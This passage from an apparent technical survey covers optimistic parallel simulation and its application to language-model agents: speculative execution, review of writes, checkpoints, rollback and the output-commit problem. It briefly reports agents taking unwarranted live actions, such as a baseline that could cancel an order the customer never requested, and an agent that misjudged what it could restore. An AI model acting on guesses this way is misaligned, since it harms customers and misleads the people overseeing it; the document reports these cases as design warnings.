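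In Breathing Time Buckets, a method by Jeff Steinman, each process handles its events and stores any new messages instead of sending them. It stops when it reaches the earliest timestamp among its stored messages. Suppose process A handles events at 20, 23 and 26, and its earliest stored message is for time 28. Process B handles events at 21 and 24, and its earliest stored message is for time 25. No new message can affect anything before 25, the earlier of the two times, so the events at 20, 21, 23 and 24 are final, and the processes can send the messages that resulted from them. A's event at 26 might be wrong, but A can redo it without notifying other processes. According to *Adaptive Protocols for Parallel Discrete Event Simulation* (Das, 1996), the method can be quite efficient if each round contains enough events.

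### How well fixed windows work

Widening the window keeps processors busier but causes more rollbacks. In *Analysis of Bounded Time Warp and Comparison with YAWNS* (1996), Dickens, Nicol and colleagues calculated the best width for a simulated network of busy servers that pass jobs to one another at random. At that width, each process handled only about two events per window on average.

Their model also explains why wide windows cost so much. As the window grows, each of these three quantities grows roughly in proportion to its width:

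- the number of rounds of corrections before every process has finished the window
- the number of rollbacks in each round
- the number of events that a process has to redo in each rollback

The total work therefore grows at least with the cube of the width. A wider window also covers more simulated time, so the work per unit of simulated time grows at least with the square. Once a window is far too wide, doubling its width means about four times as much work for each simulated minute. The model overestimates this growth for very wide windows because it assumes that every late message causes its own rollback, but a process that finds two late messages at once rolls back only once, to the earlier one.

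Dickens and colleagues also compared Bounded Time Warp with YAWNS, which makes its windows small enough to guarantee that all the work inside them is correct. With one process on each processor, the overhead of Bounded Time Warp grew with the logarithm of the number of processes, while that of YAWNS grew with the square root. Going from 100 processes to 10,000 would multiply the overhead of YAWNS by ten, but that of Bounded Time Warp by less than two if we leave out synchronisation.

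YAWNS did better when each processor ran many processes, or when saving states added a lot of overhead. Its growing disadvantage also disappeared if every job took at least some minimum time, because that minimum provides lookahead. The researchers warn that small changes to their assumptions would alter the numbers. They conclude that overhead such as state saving and problem size affect performance more than the choice of method.

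In the difficult test by Jones and Das, a fixed window turned a slowdown into a modest speed-up. With the best width, 32 processors were 3.6 times as fast as one. The researchers then moved the processes that were furthest behind to different processors, so that they didn't compete with one another. The table shows the best speed-up they found with a window, with moving processes, and with both.

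| Cost of moving a process, compared with sending a message | Window alone | Moving alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.6 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

A window leaves a processor idle when all of its processes have reached the window's edge. Moving a slow process to that processor can help it catch up, which lets GVT and the window advance. When moving processes had little overhead, the window added no benefit, since the processes stayed close together in virtual time anyway.

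These numbers come from a model of Time Warp rather than a working system. The model ignored the overhead of saving states and calculating GVT, and the workload was deliberately one of the worst for Time Warp. The results show that a window can prevent a collapse, but an ordinary simulation might gain much less from one.

### Fixed and adaptive windows

Das reports that the best setting usually lies between waiting for a guarantee and running ahead without limit, but that people who write simulations find it hard to choose it. The best setting can also change during a run. Several researchers have therefore designed methods that adjust the limit automatically.

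A simple approach is to give less processor time to processes that have recently rolled back. A team that included Jefferson tried this in 1989 and found no significant gain over ordinary Time Warp. Past rollbacks may be a poor guide, because a process can roll back often just because another one keeps sending it late messages.

Other methods estimate the overhead of waiting and of running ahead. In Adaptive Time Warp, each process pauses between events, with the length of the pause set to minimise the total time it spends waiting and undoing mistakes. Ferscha and Lüthi used a more detailed model that includes how likely a rollback is and how much overhead it would add. Their method outperformed Time Warp in the simulations they tried.

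A process can also forecast the timestamp of the next message. In an example from Ferscha and Tripathi, the last message to reach a process had the timestamp 0.37, and timestamps have been rising by an average of 0.185, so the forecast for the next one is about 0.555. This is earlier than the process's own next event, at 0.79, so the process waits briefly before handling that event. The next message arrives with the timestamp 0.73 and creates an event at 0.78, which has to be handled before the one at 0.79. The forecast was well off, but it correctly placed the message before 0.79, so waiting prevented a rollback.

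The process decides at random whether to wait, so such a forecast isn't a strict limit. The probability of waiting is 50% when the process's clock reaches the forecast time and higher after that. The probability rises more steeply when confidence in the forecast is greater.

All these methods rely on what a single process can observe. In *NPSI adaptive synchronization algorithms for PDES*, Srinivasan and Reynolds (1994) argue that a process needs up-to-date information about the whole simulation, because its own history may not show that it has run far ahead of the others. Their Elastic Time Algorithm uses such information, and in their tests it could use less time and memory than Time Warp.

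But no method is fastest for every simulation. In *Adaptive algorithms vs. Time Warp*, Srinivasan and Reynolds proved that Time Warp can be arbitrarily faster than a broad class of methods that adapt by waiting. They also proved that the Elastic Time Algorithm, which belongs to this class, can be arbitrarily faster than Time Warp.

Most of these comparisons are with Time Warp without any limit, so they don't show that an adaptive window beats a well-chosen fixed one. For a steady workload, a fixed window may be enough. In the model by Dickens and colleagues, the time spent saving states didn't change the best width. The best width nearly doubled only when synchronising took more than three times as long as all the work in the window. Adaptive methods are easier to justify when the workload changes during the run or nobody has time to tune the window.

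### How much carries over to AI agents

Time Warp can undo mistakes because the simulator controls everything a mistake can reach. Every recipient keeps checkpoints and processes antimessages, and after a rollback it has no record of the cancelled message. Outside a simulator, a person who has read a mistaken email may already have moved a meeting, and an online shop may already have shipped an order. A correction or cancellation can then only compensate for the mistake, whereas an antimessage would erase its effects.

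Jefferson also proposed Time Warp for databases. Every record and every program that uses the database would have to become a process that exchanges timestamped messages. A company might have enough control to do this for its own database, but not for its customers' inboxes.

Repeating the work is harder for an agent too. In Time Warp, an event always gives the same result if the state and the messages are the same. A language model may produce a different output from the same prompt, and a website may have changed in the meantime. An agent that goes back to step 12 may therefore do something different at step 14, even if the new information is irrelevant to that step. Lazy cancellation would help less often, since the second run would rarely produce exactly the same message.

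The agent may not find out that it needs to go back. In a simulation, the timestamp on a late message reveals the problem. But if a colleague edits a file after the agent has read it, the agent usually gets no notice and has to check for itself. It is also impossible to calculate GVT for the outside world, because people can make changes at any time. A lease on a file can provide a similar limit, but only for that file and only until the lease expires.

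Jefferson's argument about lost work is also weaker if each model call costs money. Suppose each step costs $0.10, and an agent takes ten steps while it waits for the result of a check that fails 20% of the time. If it has to discard all ten steps after a failure, it wastes an average of $0.20 per check, which may be worth paying to save ten minutes.

The rule that output must wait is easier to apply to AI agents. Like Time Warp, an agent can hold back an irreversible action until it has confirmed everything the action depends on.

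Until then, it can work in the way Reynolds calls aggressive but without risk. While a person is still checking the list of 50 reports, the archiving agent could copy them all to a private folder and draft the email to colleagues. If the person takes a report off the list, the agent deletes that copy and corrects the draft. Nobody else has seen the copy or the draft, and the original reports are still where they were.

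## Speculative execution in language-model agents

A language-model agent spends most of its time waiting, either for the model to choose an action or for a tool to carry it out. Speculative execution uses that time to start steps that will probably come next. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that do this. The agents differ in what they guess and how they check a guess before its results can affect the task.

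### Guessing actions and guessing observations

A system can predict the agent's next action and start the tool while the model is still generating that action. It can also predict the observation, meaning what the tool will return, so that the model can continue while the tool is still running.

Suppose a model takes 5 seconds to choose each action, and the next action is a test run that takes 60 seconds. One correct guess of either kind saves at most 5 seconds, because only 5 seconds of the model's work overlaps with the tests. To save more time, the system has to guess several steps ahead.

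*SpecHop* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) guesses search results for agents that answer questions through a series of searches. While a search runs, a faster model answers the same sub-question from memory, and the agent uses that guess to start its next search. When the real result arrives, a program compares the two answers. If they differ, the system discards everything that followed from the guess. On one set of questions, GPT-4o guessed correctly 68% of the time, which cut the estimated running time by 40%.

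The agent must compare its guesses with the real results. When it relied entirely on guesses from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of exactly correct answers on the same set fell from 68.7% to 38.7%.

### How Speculative Actions works

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, start the agent's next action early. They predict it by first guessing the response to the current one:

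1. The agent makes a real call, for example to a search engine or a slow model.
2. A faster model guesses one or more possible responses.
3. For each guess, the system works out which call the agent would make next, launches that call and stores the pending result.
4. When the real response arrives, the agent works out its real next call. If the system has already launched the same call with the same parameters, the agent uses the stored result. Otherwise it makes the call as usual.

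The guessed response doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it leads to the right next call.

The researchers tried this in chess games between two slow models. While one player was thinking, the system guessed three possible moves and started working out the other player's reply to each. One of the guesses was right in 54.7% of turns, and the games took 19.5% less time. The system also correctly predicted 22% to 38% of tool calls in simulated customer service for an online shop, and up to 46% for questions that needed several Wikipedia lookups. The researchers measured only prediction accuracy in these last two tests, so the results don't show whether the agents still completed their tasks.

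Ye and colleagues also derive how much time the method can save. If p is the chance that at least one guess leads to the right call, s is the average time a guess takes and t is the average time of a real call, then over a long task

share of time saved = p/(1 + p) × t/(s + t).

With p = 0.5 and guesses ten times as fast as real calls, the saving is about 30%. Even perfect, instant guesses save only 50%, because the algorithm makes no new guess during a step that uses a stored result, so it can skip at most every second wait. Using the same recorded searches for both methods, Saberi and colleagues estimated that guessing one step ahead cut the time by 22%, while their own method, which keeps guessing further ahead, cut it by 40%.

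### When the result stays the same

Ye and colleagues call their method "lossless", meaning that the agent ends up with the same result as it would without speculation. This holds only if unneeded calls have no visible effect outside the system, or if the system can roll them back. Analysing a chess position that never arises is harmless. But the method also allows repairs such as refunds, which compensate for an action rather than roll it back.

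The stored result must also still be correct when the agent uses it. Suppose an agent is cancelling an order, and the system correctly guesses that the agent will check the order's status next. If the status check runs before the cancellation goes through, the stored result shows an active order. The printed algorithm would accept this result because it compares only the call and its parameters. The problem doesn't arise in chess because the parameters include the whole board. The researchers' safeguards include "semantic guards", which confirm that state changes are equivalent, but the algorithm doesn't specify one.

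One experiment was intentionally not lossless. A fast model adjusted a Linux scheduling setting every second, and a slower model overrode it every 10 to 15 seconds. After the researchers chose a bad setting, the 95th-percentile response time averaged 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 milliseconds with the slow model alone. Speculation without a check is reasonable here because a bad setting does little harm in the second before it is replaced.

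### Matching the action and its starting state

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, deal with outdated results by recording the state from which each early action started. Their system guesses both actions and observations for agents that work on a command line. It runs predicted actions in isolated copies of the environment, so a wrong guess can't damage the original. Each step works as follows:

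1. While the main model chooses an action, a second model predicts likely actions. The system runs each one in its own copy and records which version of the files the copy started from.
2. When the main model has chosen, the system looks for a copy that ran exactly the same action from the current version of the files. If there is none, it runs the action from the current version.
3. If the action is still running, a small model guesses its output. The main model starts on the next step from each guess.
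4. When the real output arrives, the system keeps the continuation whose guess matches it byte for byte. If no guess matches, the main model starts again from the real output.
5. The copy in which the action ran becomes the current environment. The system discards copies that started from an outdated version and launches new predictions.

Suppose the agent is fixing a bug, and the system predicts that the agent will soon run the tests, so it starts them in a copy. If the agent only reads files in the meantime, the version stays the same and the results may be ready when the agent asks for them. If the agent edits a file, the system discards the results, even if the tests never use that file.

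*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower check. It records which files each command run early has read, and rejects the result only if one of those files has changed. This keeps more of the work, but the system has to trace everything a command reads. Commands it can't trace, such as those that use the network, run in their normal order.

Some correct guesses save far more time than others. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, 17% of tool calls lasted a second or more, and these accounted for 97% of all tool time. Their system ranks guessed outputs by multiplying the probability of each by the time such a call usually takes. A 10% chance of hiding 60 seconds (6 seconds on average) therefore ranks above a 90% chance of hiding one second (0.9 seconds on average). In a test with two agents, this ranking hid an average of 60.5 seconds per run, compared with 47.6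 seconds when ranking by probability alone.

### Accuracy by prediction depth

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a whole chain of predicted actions matched what the agent then did. The last column shows the match rate expected if each prediction succeeded independently at the one-step rate.

| Prediction depth | Measured share of fully correct chains | Share if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|
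| 1 step | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 3 steps | 2.4% | 0.209³ = 0.9% |
| 5 steps | 1.2% | 0.209⁵ = 0.04% |

Accuracy falls quickly as chains get longer, but much less than it would if the steps were independent. At five steps, the measured rate is about 30 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Half of the chains that were right for three steps were also right for the next two, compared with about 4% expected under independence.

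A likely reason is that some parts of a task are much more predictable than others. Suppose 5% of predictions start in a routine stretch where each guess is right 75% of the time, and elsewhere each guess is right 18% of the time. Chains of one, three and five steps would then be fully correct about 21%, 2.7% and 1.2% of the time, close to the measured rates. Many other mixtures would fit these three rates equally well, so the fit doesn't show how common routine stretches are. It does suggest that a system should predict further ahead only when it has reason to think it is in a routine stretch.

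A chain of five predicted actions is wrong almost 99% of the time. AOSPEC doesn't need a correct chain because it predicts a single later action and checks whether the files are still the same when the agent reaches that action. With 32 candidates, the correct action was among them 23.7% of the time one step ahead and 7.7% of the time ten steps ahead.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, and AOSPEC normally runs only eight copies at once. A correct prediction is also useless if the agent has changed a file in the meantime. Predicting distant actions therefore works best during long stretches of reading.

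### How much time speculation saves

Chen and colleagues tested AOSPEC on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with nine combinations of agent software and model. When the main model took 20 milliseconds per token, AOSPEC saved 11.8% of the total time on average. At 1 millisecond per token, it saved 32.5%, because tools then accounted for more of the total. The best competing method saved 4.3% and 12.2% at the same two speeds. At 10 milliseconds per token, most of the benefit went to a few very long runs. The median run time fell from 229 to 204 seconds, while the 99th percentile fell from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds.

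The researchers obtained these figures by replaying recorded runs. They calculated the model's time from the number of tokens it had produced and an assumed speed. Replaying makes the comparison fair because every method is tested on the same actions. But it can't show whether live agents would complete as many tasks, or how much the main model would slow down if it shared hardware with the guessing models.

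AOSPEC's check covers only the filesystem. A program that queries a remote database or reads the clock can give a different result even though no file has changed. Chen and colleagues exclude inputs and effects outside the filesystem, so their guarantee doesn't extend to agents that send emails or place orders.

In live runs, Yu and colleagues gave TomasuLLM and an ordinary agent the same 100 programming tasks, three times each. Both solved 41.7% on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was ±4.3 percentage points. TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast, so it took about 24% less time.

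Tests of TomasuLLM included 20 deliberately hidden dependencies that could make an early result wrong, such as a file that changed after a command had read it. TomasuLLM didn't accept any of the 20 results early. On a set of much longer tasks, it never accepted more than four guessed steps in a row, although its limit was six. The extra model calls took almost as much GPU time as the main model did.

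### Holding the first write for review

The systems above still need the main model to choose every action. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, instead let a small model choose the actions and a large one review them. Their system, SpecAgent, divides actions into reads and writes, a simpler split than the four classes introduced earlier:

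1. The small model chooses one action at a time. Reads run immediately, so each choice relies on real observations.
2. When the small model chooses a write, the system holds it and sends the draft to the large model.
3. The large model decides how many steps to accept, counting from the start of the draft. If it rejects one, it gives a reason and can propose a replacement.
4. If the large model accepts every step, the held write runs. Otherwise the system discards the first rejected step and everything after it, then runs the replacement. If there is no valid replacement, the large model chooses one action itself.
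5. If the small model makes a set number of reads in a row, usually six, they enter the agent's history without review.

For example, a customer asks for a refund. The small model finds the customer, looks up the order and checks the policy, but then tries to exchange the item. The large model accepts the three lookups and replaces the exchange with a refund.

The large model accepts any valid next step, even if it would have chosen a different one. On simulated retail tasks, telling it to accept only the step it would have taken itself lowered success from 87.7% to 82.5% and raised computation by 70%.

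Reviewing a draft is faster than writing one because a model can read many tokens at once but has to generate its output one token at a time. The saving depends on how often the large model accepts a step. Let p be that probability, n the length of a draft, v/d the length of a verdict relative to a step that the large model writes itself, and ρ the share of rejections that need a separate repair. The large model's time per accepted step, relative to doing all the work itself, is then

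R = (1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ) × v/d + ρ(1 − p).

Suppose drafts have five steps, a verdict is half as long as a step, and half of all rejections need a separate repair. R is then 0.17 if the large model accepts 90% of steps and 0.51 if it accepts 50%.

The total time also includes the small model's steps, even those the system discards. If a small-model step takes a fifth as long as a large-model step, the total is 42% of the original time at 90% acceptance and 102% at 50%, so a small model that is wrong half the time saves no time.

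### Results on four benchmarks

The small model had 4 billion parameters. In the first four rows of the table, the large model was Qwen3.5-397B, with 397 billion. The last two columns compare SpecAgent with the large model working alone, so 100% means no change.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Large model alone | SpecAgent | Time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline service | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% | 130% |
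| τ²-Bench, retail service | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 54% | 138% |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 57% | 138% |
| VitaBench, food delivery | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 69% | 187% |
| MCP-Atlas, with Qwen3.5-397B | 44.6% | 72.3% | 59.4% | 114% | 153% |
| MCP-Atlas, with GLM-5 | 44.6% | 76.2% | 67.3% | 98% | 104% |
| MCP-Atlas, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 84.2% | 74.3% | 142% | 78% |

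SpecAgent does best on the airline and retail tasks, where the small model already succeeds 80% of the time. Even there, the confidence intervals include a loss of about five percentage points.

AutomationBench has longer business workflows, which the small model rarely completes. SpecAgent succeeded on about 63 of the 600 tasks, almost a third fewer than the 91 the large model completed alone. Roughly three in four reviews led to a separate repair by the large model, compared with one in three on the airline tasks. The large model could correct individual steps, but this wasn't enough to make up for the small model's failures.

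SpecAgent saved almost no time on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers. The small model ran on a single local graphics card and took about as long per task as the large models did in the cloud. However, fees for the cloud models fell to between 59% and 81% of the original amount.

### More reviews, lower success

Wang and colleagues also tested having the large model review more often on the retail tasks. In one test, it reviewed every draft, including those with only reads. In another, the system held replies to the customer for review as well as writes. Each change lowered the success rate, more than tripled the number of calls to the large model, and made the tasks take 2.5 to 3 times as long, longer than if the large model had done everything itself.

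The researchers don't explain why success fell. One possible reason is that each review gives the large model another chance to reject a valid step. It also reviews steps without the extended reasoning it uses to choose actions. The test covers only one set of tasks, so more frequent reviews might help on other tasks, but a designer can't assume they make an agent more reliable.

SpecAgent's simple split can also cause too many reviews. In the archiving example, creating the folder, making each of the 50 copies and deleting the originals are all writes, so the large model would have to review 52 drafts. If the agent made the copies in an isolated environment, as in AOSPEC, one review before the deletion could cover them all.

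### Why the Speculative Actions baseline scored so low

Wang and colleagues also ran Speculative Actions on the airline and retail tasks. It succeeded in 72.0% and 48.5% of attempts, respectively, which is worse than the small model alone. This is probably due to the code they used rather than the method Ye and colleagues describe.

They adapted the code that Ye and colleagues had released. Whenever the large model replied to the customer, the small model guessed the customer's next message, and the large model took up to five further steps based on that guess. These steps ran in the live environment, and the code didn't limit them to reads. The code then added the results to the agent's context without comparing the guess with what the customer actually wrote, so an agent could cancel an order because of a request the customer never made.

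Ye and colleagues call for both missing safeguards. Wang and colleagues think the lack of these safeguards plausibly explains part of the low score, but they didn't investigate further. The result is therefore a warning about running guessed actions without safeguards, and gives little evidence of how well Speculative Actions would do with them.

### Are unreviewed reads harmless?

A read can cost money or disclose information, and speculation produces more reads. When Saberi and colleagues let their agent work on three stages of a question at once, the average number of searches rose from 5.5 to 10.7 per question, and the estimated price from $0.06 to $0.16. SpecAgent relies on the idea that a wrong read does no damage, because the system can remove it from the history. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside service may keep a record of a read after the agent has discarded it.

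They also send some replies without review. On τ²-Bench and VitaBench, they treat messages to the customer like database reads, because neither changes the database. But if the small model wrongly promises a refund, the company may have to honour it or disappoint the customer.

A read can also mislead the agent. Suppose two customers have the same name, and the small model opens the wrong account. It reads six records, which enter the history without review, and then tries to refund an order from that account. The large model can reject the refund, but it can't remove the six reads, and its instructions describe the history as "confirmed". If it misses the error, it may approve the refund because the order number and amount match the records.

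The reviewer may also lack the information needed to detect errors. On VitaBench, the system shortens tool results before the large model receives them, and on MCP-Atlas it shortens the older ones. Any record the small model never looked up is missing from the history. Song and colleagues found this kind of error earlier, when agents treated part of a patient's records as the complete set.

The strong results on the airline and retail tasks suggest that misleading reads were rare or that the reviewer caught them. But Wang and colleagues didn't plant misleading reads to measure how often the reviewer catches them.

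*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) shows that accepting unchecked steps can make an agent fail more often. The paper's system looks for common sequences of actions and accepts several steps at once after a large model has chosen only the first. In simulated telecom support, a version without further checks succeeded on 96.48% of tasks, compared with 99.52% for an ordinary agent, so it failed about seven times as often. Matching a common sequence correctly predicted the agent's next steps only 34.6% of the time, but this rose to 87.9% when a small model had also carried out the same steps and the large model had chosen the first. With all its checks, the system matched the ordinary agent's success rate and took 18.6% less time.

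These numbers show that a plausible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the steps are right. The unchecked steps included more than reads, so the numbers don't measure how often reads alone would mislead an agent.

Reviewing every read made SpecAgent slower and less successful, so a more targeted check may work better. Before the large model reviews a write, the system could reread the affected record and show it in full, along with the customer's original request. In the example of the two customers, the large model could then compare the account holder's address with the one the customer gave. This would add no more than a few reads per conversation on the airline and retail tasks, where the large model was called only about three times per conversation.

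## Checkpoints and rollback for agents that use tools

Speculative systems usually find a wrong guess within a few steps and discard the work that followed from it. An agent may also discover, much later, that an action it intended was a mistake. To recover, it needs a checkpoint from before the mistake that covers everything the mistake changed. A checkpoint cannot reverse effects that have already left the system, so the agent also needs another way to deal with those.

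### What a checkpoint must contain

A checkpoint needs to include the agent's conversation as well as its files. Suppose the archiving agent creates the "archive" folder, copies some reports, and then rolls back only its files to the start. Its conversation still contains a record that the folder exists, so the agent may keep copying into a missing folder, which is the error that destroyed the reports in the original example.

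The table gives other examples of what can go wrong when a rollback restores only some of the state.

| Part that the rollback leaves out | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Files | The agent no longer has a record of adding a line to a settings file, so it adds the line again |
| Running programs | A program still holds newer data in memory and writes it over a restored file |
| Databases | The restored code looks for a table that the agent has since renamed |
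| The agent's context (its conversation and notes) | The agent relies on a folder that no longer exists |
| Pending effects, such as queued emails | An email announces a change that the rollback has removed |

Restoring old permissions from a checkpoint could give an agent access that someone has since withdrawn. The experimental system in *Agent libOS* (2026) saves an agent's messages, pending actions and permission data. When it starts a second copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it removes permissions that have expired or been revoked. It also drops the pending actions from the new copy, so the two copies can't both carry them out.

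Running programs are the hardest part to save. *SPROUT* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, avoids the problem by banning background programs. The system saves the files and the matching conversation after all of each turn's commands have finished. Since none of the agent's programs are still running at that point, the system doesn't need to save any memory. The drawback is that the agent can't, for example, keep a web server running between turns.

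Other systems differ in how much of the environment they cover. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the agent's working folder after each step. Restoring a checkpoint deletes files the agent created, reverses its edits and brings back files it deleted, but only in locations the system tracks. *Planarian* (2026) also covers remote state, and tells the agent what was restored and how earlier attempts turned out.

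*AgentRewind* keeps its saved copies outside the working folder, where a command that deletes the folder can't reach them. The user should also be able to start a rollback without the agent's help, since the agent may be wrong about what it can restore, as the Replit agent was.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means losing more work after a failure. John W. Young published an approximation for the best interval in 1974. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up about C/T of the running time. A failure happens once every M on average and destroys about half an interval of work, so failures take up about T/(2M). The total is

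share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest when

T = √(2CM).

This is the same trade-off as in the formula for k, with saving in place of planning. If saving a checkpoint takes 6 seconds and failures are an hour apart on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 6 × 3,600), or about 208 seconds. The system then loses 5.8% of its time to saving and repeated work, compared with 10.8% if it saved every minute and 9.3% if it saved every ten minutes.

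Faster saving allows more frequent checkpoints. The simulation method in *Grid Checkpointing*, for example, saves only the parts of memory that have changed since the last checkpoint. If a similar method cut the saving time from 6 seconds to 0.06, the best interval between checkpoints would fall to about 21 seconds. An agent could then save after nearly every step, as the system in *SPROUT* does.

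Young's approximation assumes that failures happen at random, that the system detects them at once, and that the only loss is time. For an agent, M is the average time between mistakes that need a rollback, which a designer has to estimate from past runs. Mistakes are more likely at some steps than others, so an agent should save a checkpoint just before a risky command, even if it saved one a minute ago.

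### Why older checkpoints matter

When a mistake goes unnoticed, the system saves it in its checkpoints. Suppose the system saves every 208 seconds, and up to 15 minutes can pass before a test reveals a mistake. The five most recent checkpoints may then all contain it, so the system has to keep at least six.

Nobody can calculate how late an agent's mistake might surface, so agents can't use Time Warp's method of calculating when an old checkpoint is no longer needed. One compromise is to keep every checkpoint from the past hour, one per hour for the past day, and one per day before that. Undoing an old mistake then requires repeating more work, but it is still possible.

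The latest checkpoint may also be the wrong one to restore if several parties save checkpoints. *Checkpoint-based rollback recovery in session programming* (2023) gives the example of a video service whose customer saves a checkpoint before choosing the picture quality. The service then saves its own. When the customer asks for a rollback, the system restores the service's checkpoint, so the customer can't change the picture quality. The paper's remedy is to save at better moments. It rejects letting people name the checkpoint they want, because that would make the system's behaviour more complicated.

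### SetupX and its stack of snapshots

Many mistakes in software installation surface late. An agent might install an older version of a library to fix one error, add two more packages, and only then find that the older version breaks the tests. Uninstalling it may not undo everything that installing it changed.

In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an agent that prepares software projects to run inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. The agent can look up fixes that worked on other projects. Before it tries one, the system saves a snapshot of the container to the top of a stack.

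If the fix fails immediately, the system restores that snapshot. If the fix seems to work, the snapshot stays on the stack and the agent moves on. When a later test reveals a conflict, the agent can go back several snapshots at once. In the library example, if all three installations were stored fixes, the agent could go back three snapshots and try a different version.

Ordinary commands don't create snapshots. To undo a bad command, the agent has to return to the last snapshot before it and lose any good work in between. Snapshots save the container's files but not its running programs, which the agent may have to restart.

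The researchers tested the agent, SetupX, on 100 Python projects. One language-model agent inspected each finished setup for faults, and another checked every fault it reported. SetupX passed on 92 projects, Claude Code on 73, and ExecutionAgent, a specialised setup tool, on 59. All three used the same language model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Without the stored fixes, SetupX passed on 82.

These results don't show how much the snapshots helped, because none of the comparisons removed only the stack. SetupX takes its snapshots when it tries a stored fix, so the version without stored fixes may have had no snapshots either. The loss of ten projects could therefore reflect both changes. The researchers also ran each system only once per project.

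A snapshot is worth returning to only if the setup in it works, and simple checks can be misleading. For EnvBench, another setup tool, 90% of the projects passed an automatic code check, but only 38% passed the two-agent inspection. An agent that relied on the automatic check would have labelled many broken setups as safe to return to.

### Restoring the environment but keeping the lesson

A rollback that restores the agent's conversation also removes its record of what went wrong, so the agent may make the same mistake again. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, restore both the environment and the conversation but keep a separate memory that the rollback doesn't affect. They call the method rollback-induced reflection, or RIR:

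1. The agent can request a rollback at any time. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, also inspects the agent's progress every four to eight steps.
2. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the model picks out a range of steps that probably contains the mistake. It then chooses the latest checkpoint in that range at which the cause of the failure is absent.
3. The model writes down why the attempt failed and what it had achieved. These notes join a memory that also holds the goal and facts about the environment.
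4. The system restores the checkpoint and gives the agent the updated memory.

The memory leaves out the agent's current location and what it is carrying, because a rollback can change both. In one simulated household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle in the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The rollback undid the move, but the memory still listed the contents of the cabinets the agent had searched. The agent then tried a countertop it hadn't visited and found the soap bottle.

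The table shows success rates on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based world of simple science experiments. "Rollback only" restores checkpoints without giving the agent the notes, and "reflection only" gives it the notes without restoring anything.

| Language model | Ordinary agent | Rollback only | Reflection only | Both (RIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 36.7% |
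| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 79.7% |

With the two stronger models, the combination gained four to six points over the better of its two parts. With Qwen3-14B, it gained just over one point, or about three tasks, which could easily be chance. Across ScienceWorld and two other benchmarks, RIR's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 points higher than that of the best competing method for each model. In one of the nine individual comparisons, it did worse than a method that starts over with a written lesson.

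The choice of checkpoint mattered a great deal. With Qwen3.8-27B, the version that never rolled back succeeded in 75.6% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 71.6% for a version that always went back to the start and 72.0% for one that chose a checkpoint in a single step. Rolling back to a poorly chosen checkpoint can evidently do more harm than carrying on with good notes.

The reviewer also seems to help. When reviews took place only at the agent's request, the success rate was 73.4% with each of the two stronger models. But more reviews weren't always better. With DeepSeek-V3, a version that combined requested reviews with reviews at fixed intervals did more reviews and rollbacks than RIR but succeeded in only 69.0% of tasks.

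A wrong lesson can also remain in memory after a rollback. In a task that required a clean cloth, the agent picked up a hand towel and then couldn't pick up anything else. The simulator replied only "Nothing happens", so the model concluded that the other objects were impossible to pick up, and its memory recorded this about the cloth it needed. The fourth rollback returned the agent to a point where its hand was empty, but it picked up the towel again. It used up all 100 steps and nine rollbacks without finishing. The agent should retest such lessons before relying on them, because they are the model's own statements.

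SetupX's agent decides when to roll back and how far, while RIR's agent can only request a rollback. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they can't show which arrangement is better.

Restoring a state was also easier in these tests than it would be for most working agents. In ScienceWorld and the household simulator, the system could reset the world and replay the agent's actions up to the checkpoint. Replaying a working agent's actions could send every email a second time. In the third benchmark, the system restored files in a local folder.

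### The output-commit problem

A system can't safely release an effect to the outside world while it may still roll back the state that caused it. Researchers call this the output-commit problem. Time Warp solves it with global virtual time. An agent can't calculate that, so it needs another rule.

An agent that rolls back may also lose its record of an action and repeat it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares 12 systems that save and restore agents. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, returning to an earlier checkpoint makes the agent repeat the later steps, including tool calls, so it may make the same payment twice. CrewAI, a similar framework, doesn't repeat tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. By default, though, it saves only when a task finishes, so if a task is interrupted after making a payment, the last checkpoint may not include that payment.

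One remedy is to leave the record of outside effects untouched during a rollback, as the system in *Agent libOS* does. But if the system crashes after making a payment and before recording it, it will pay again. Recording the payment first prevents this, but a crash before the payment then means that nobody gets paid.

The usual solution is for the system to save its decision to pay, together with a unique number for the payment, before it contacts the bank. It then sends the request with that number and repeats it until the bank confirms. The bank ignores any request whose number it has already received, so repeating the request has no further effect. Engineers call such a request idempotent. *Principles for Inconsistency* (2009) describes the same approach for business software, where real-world actions typically come after the commit because a failed transaction won't undo them.

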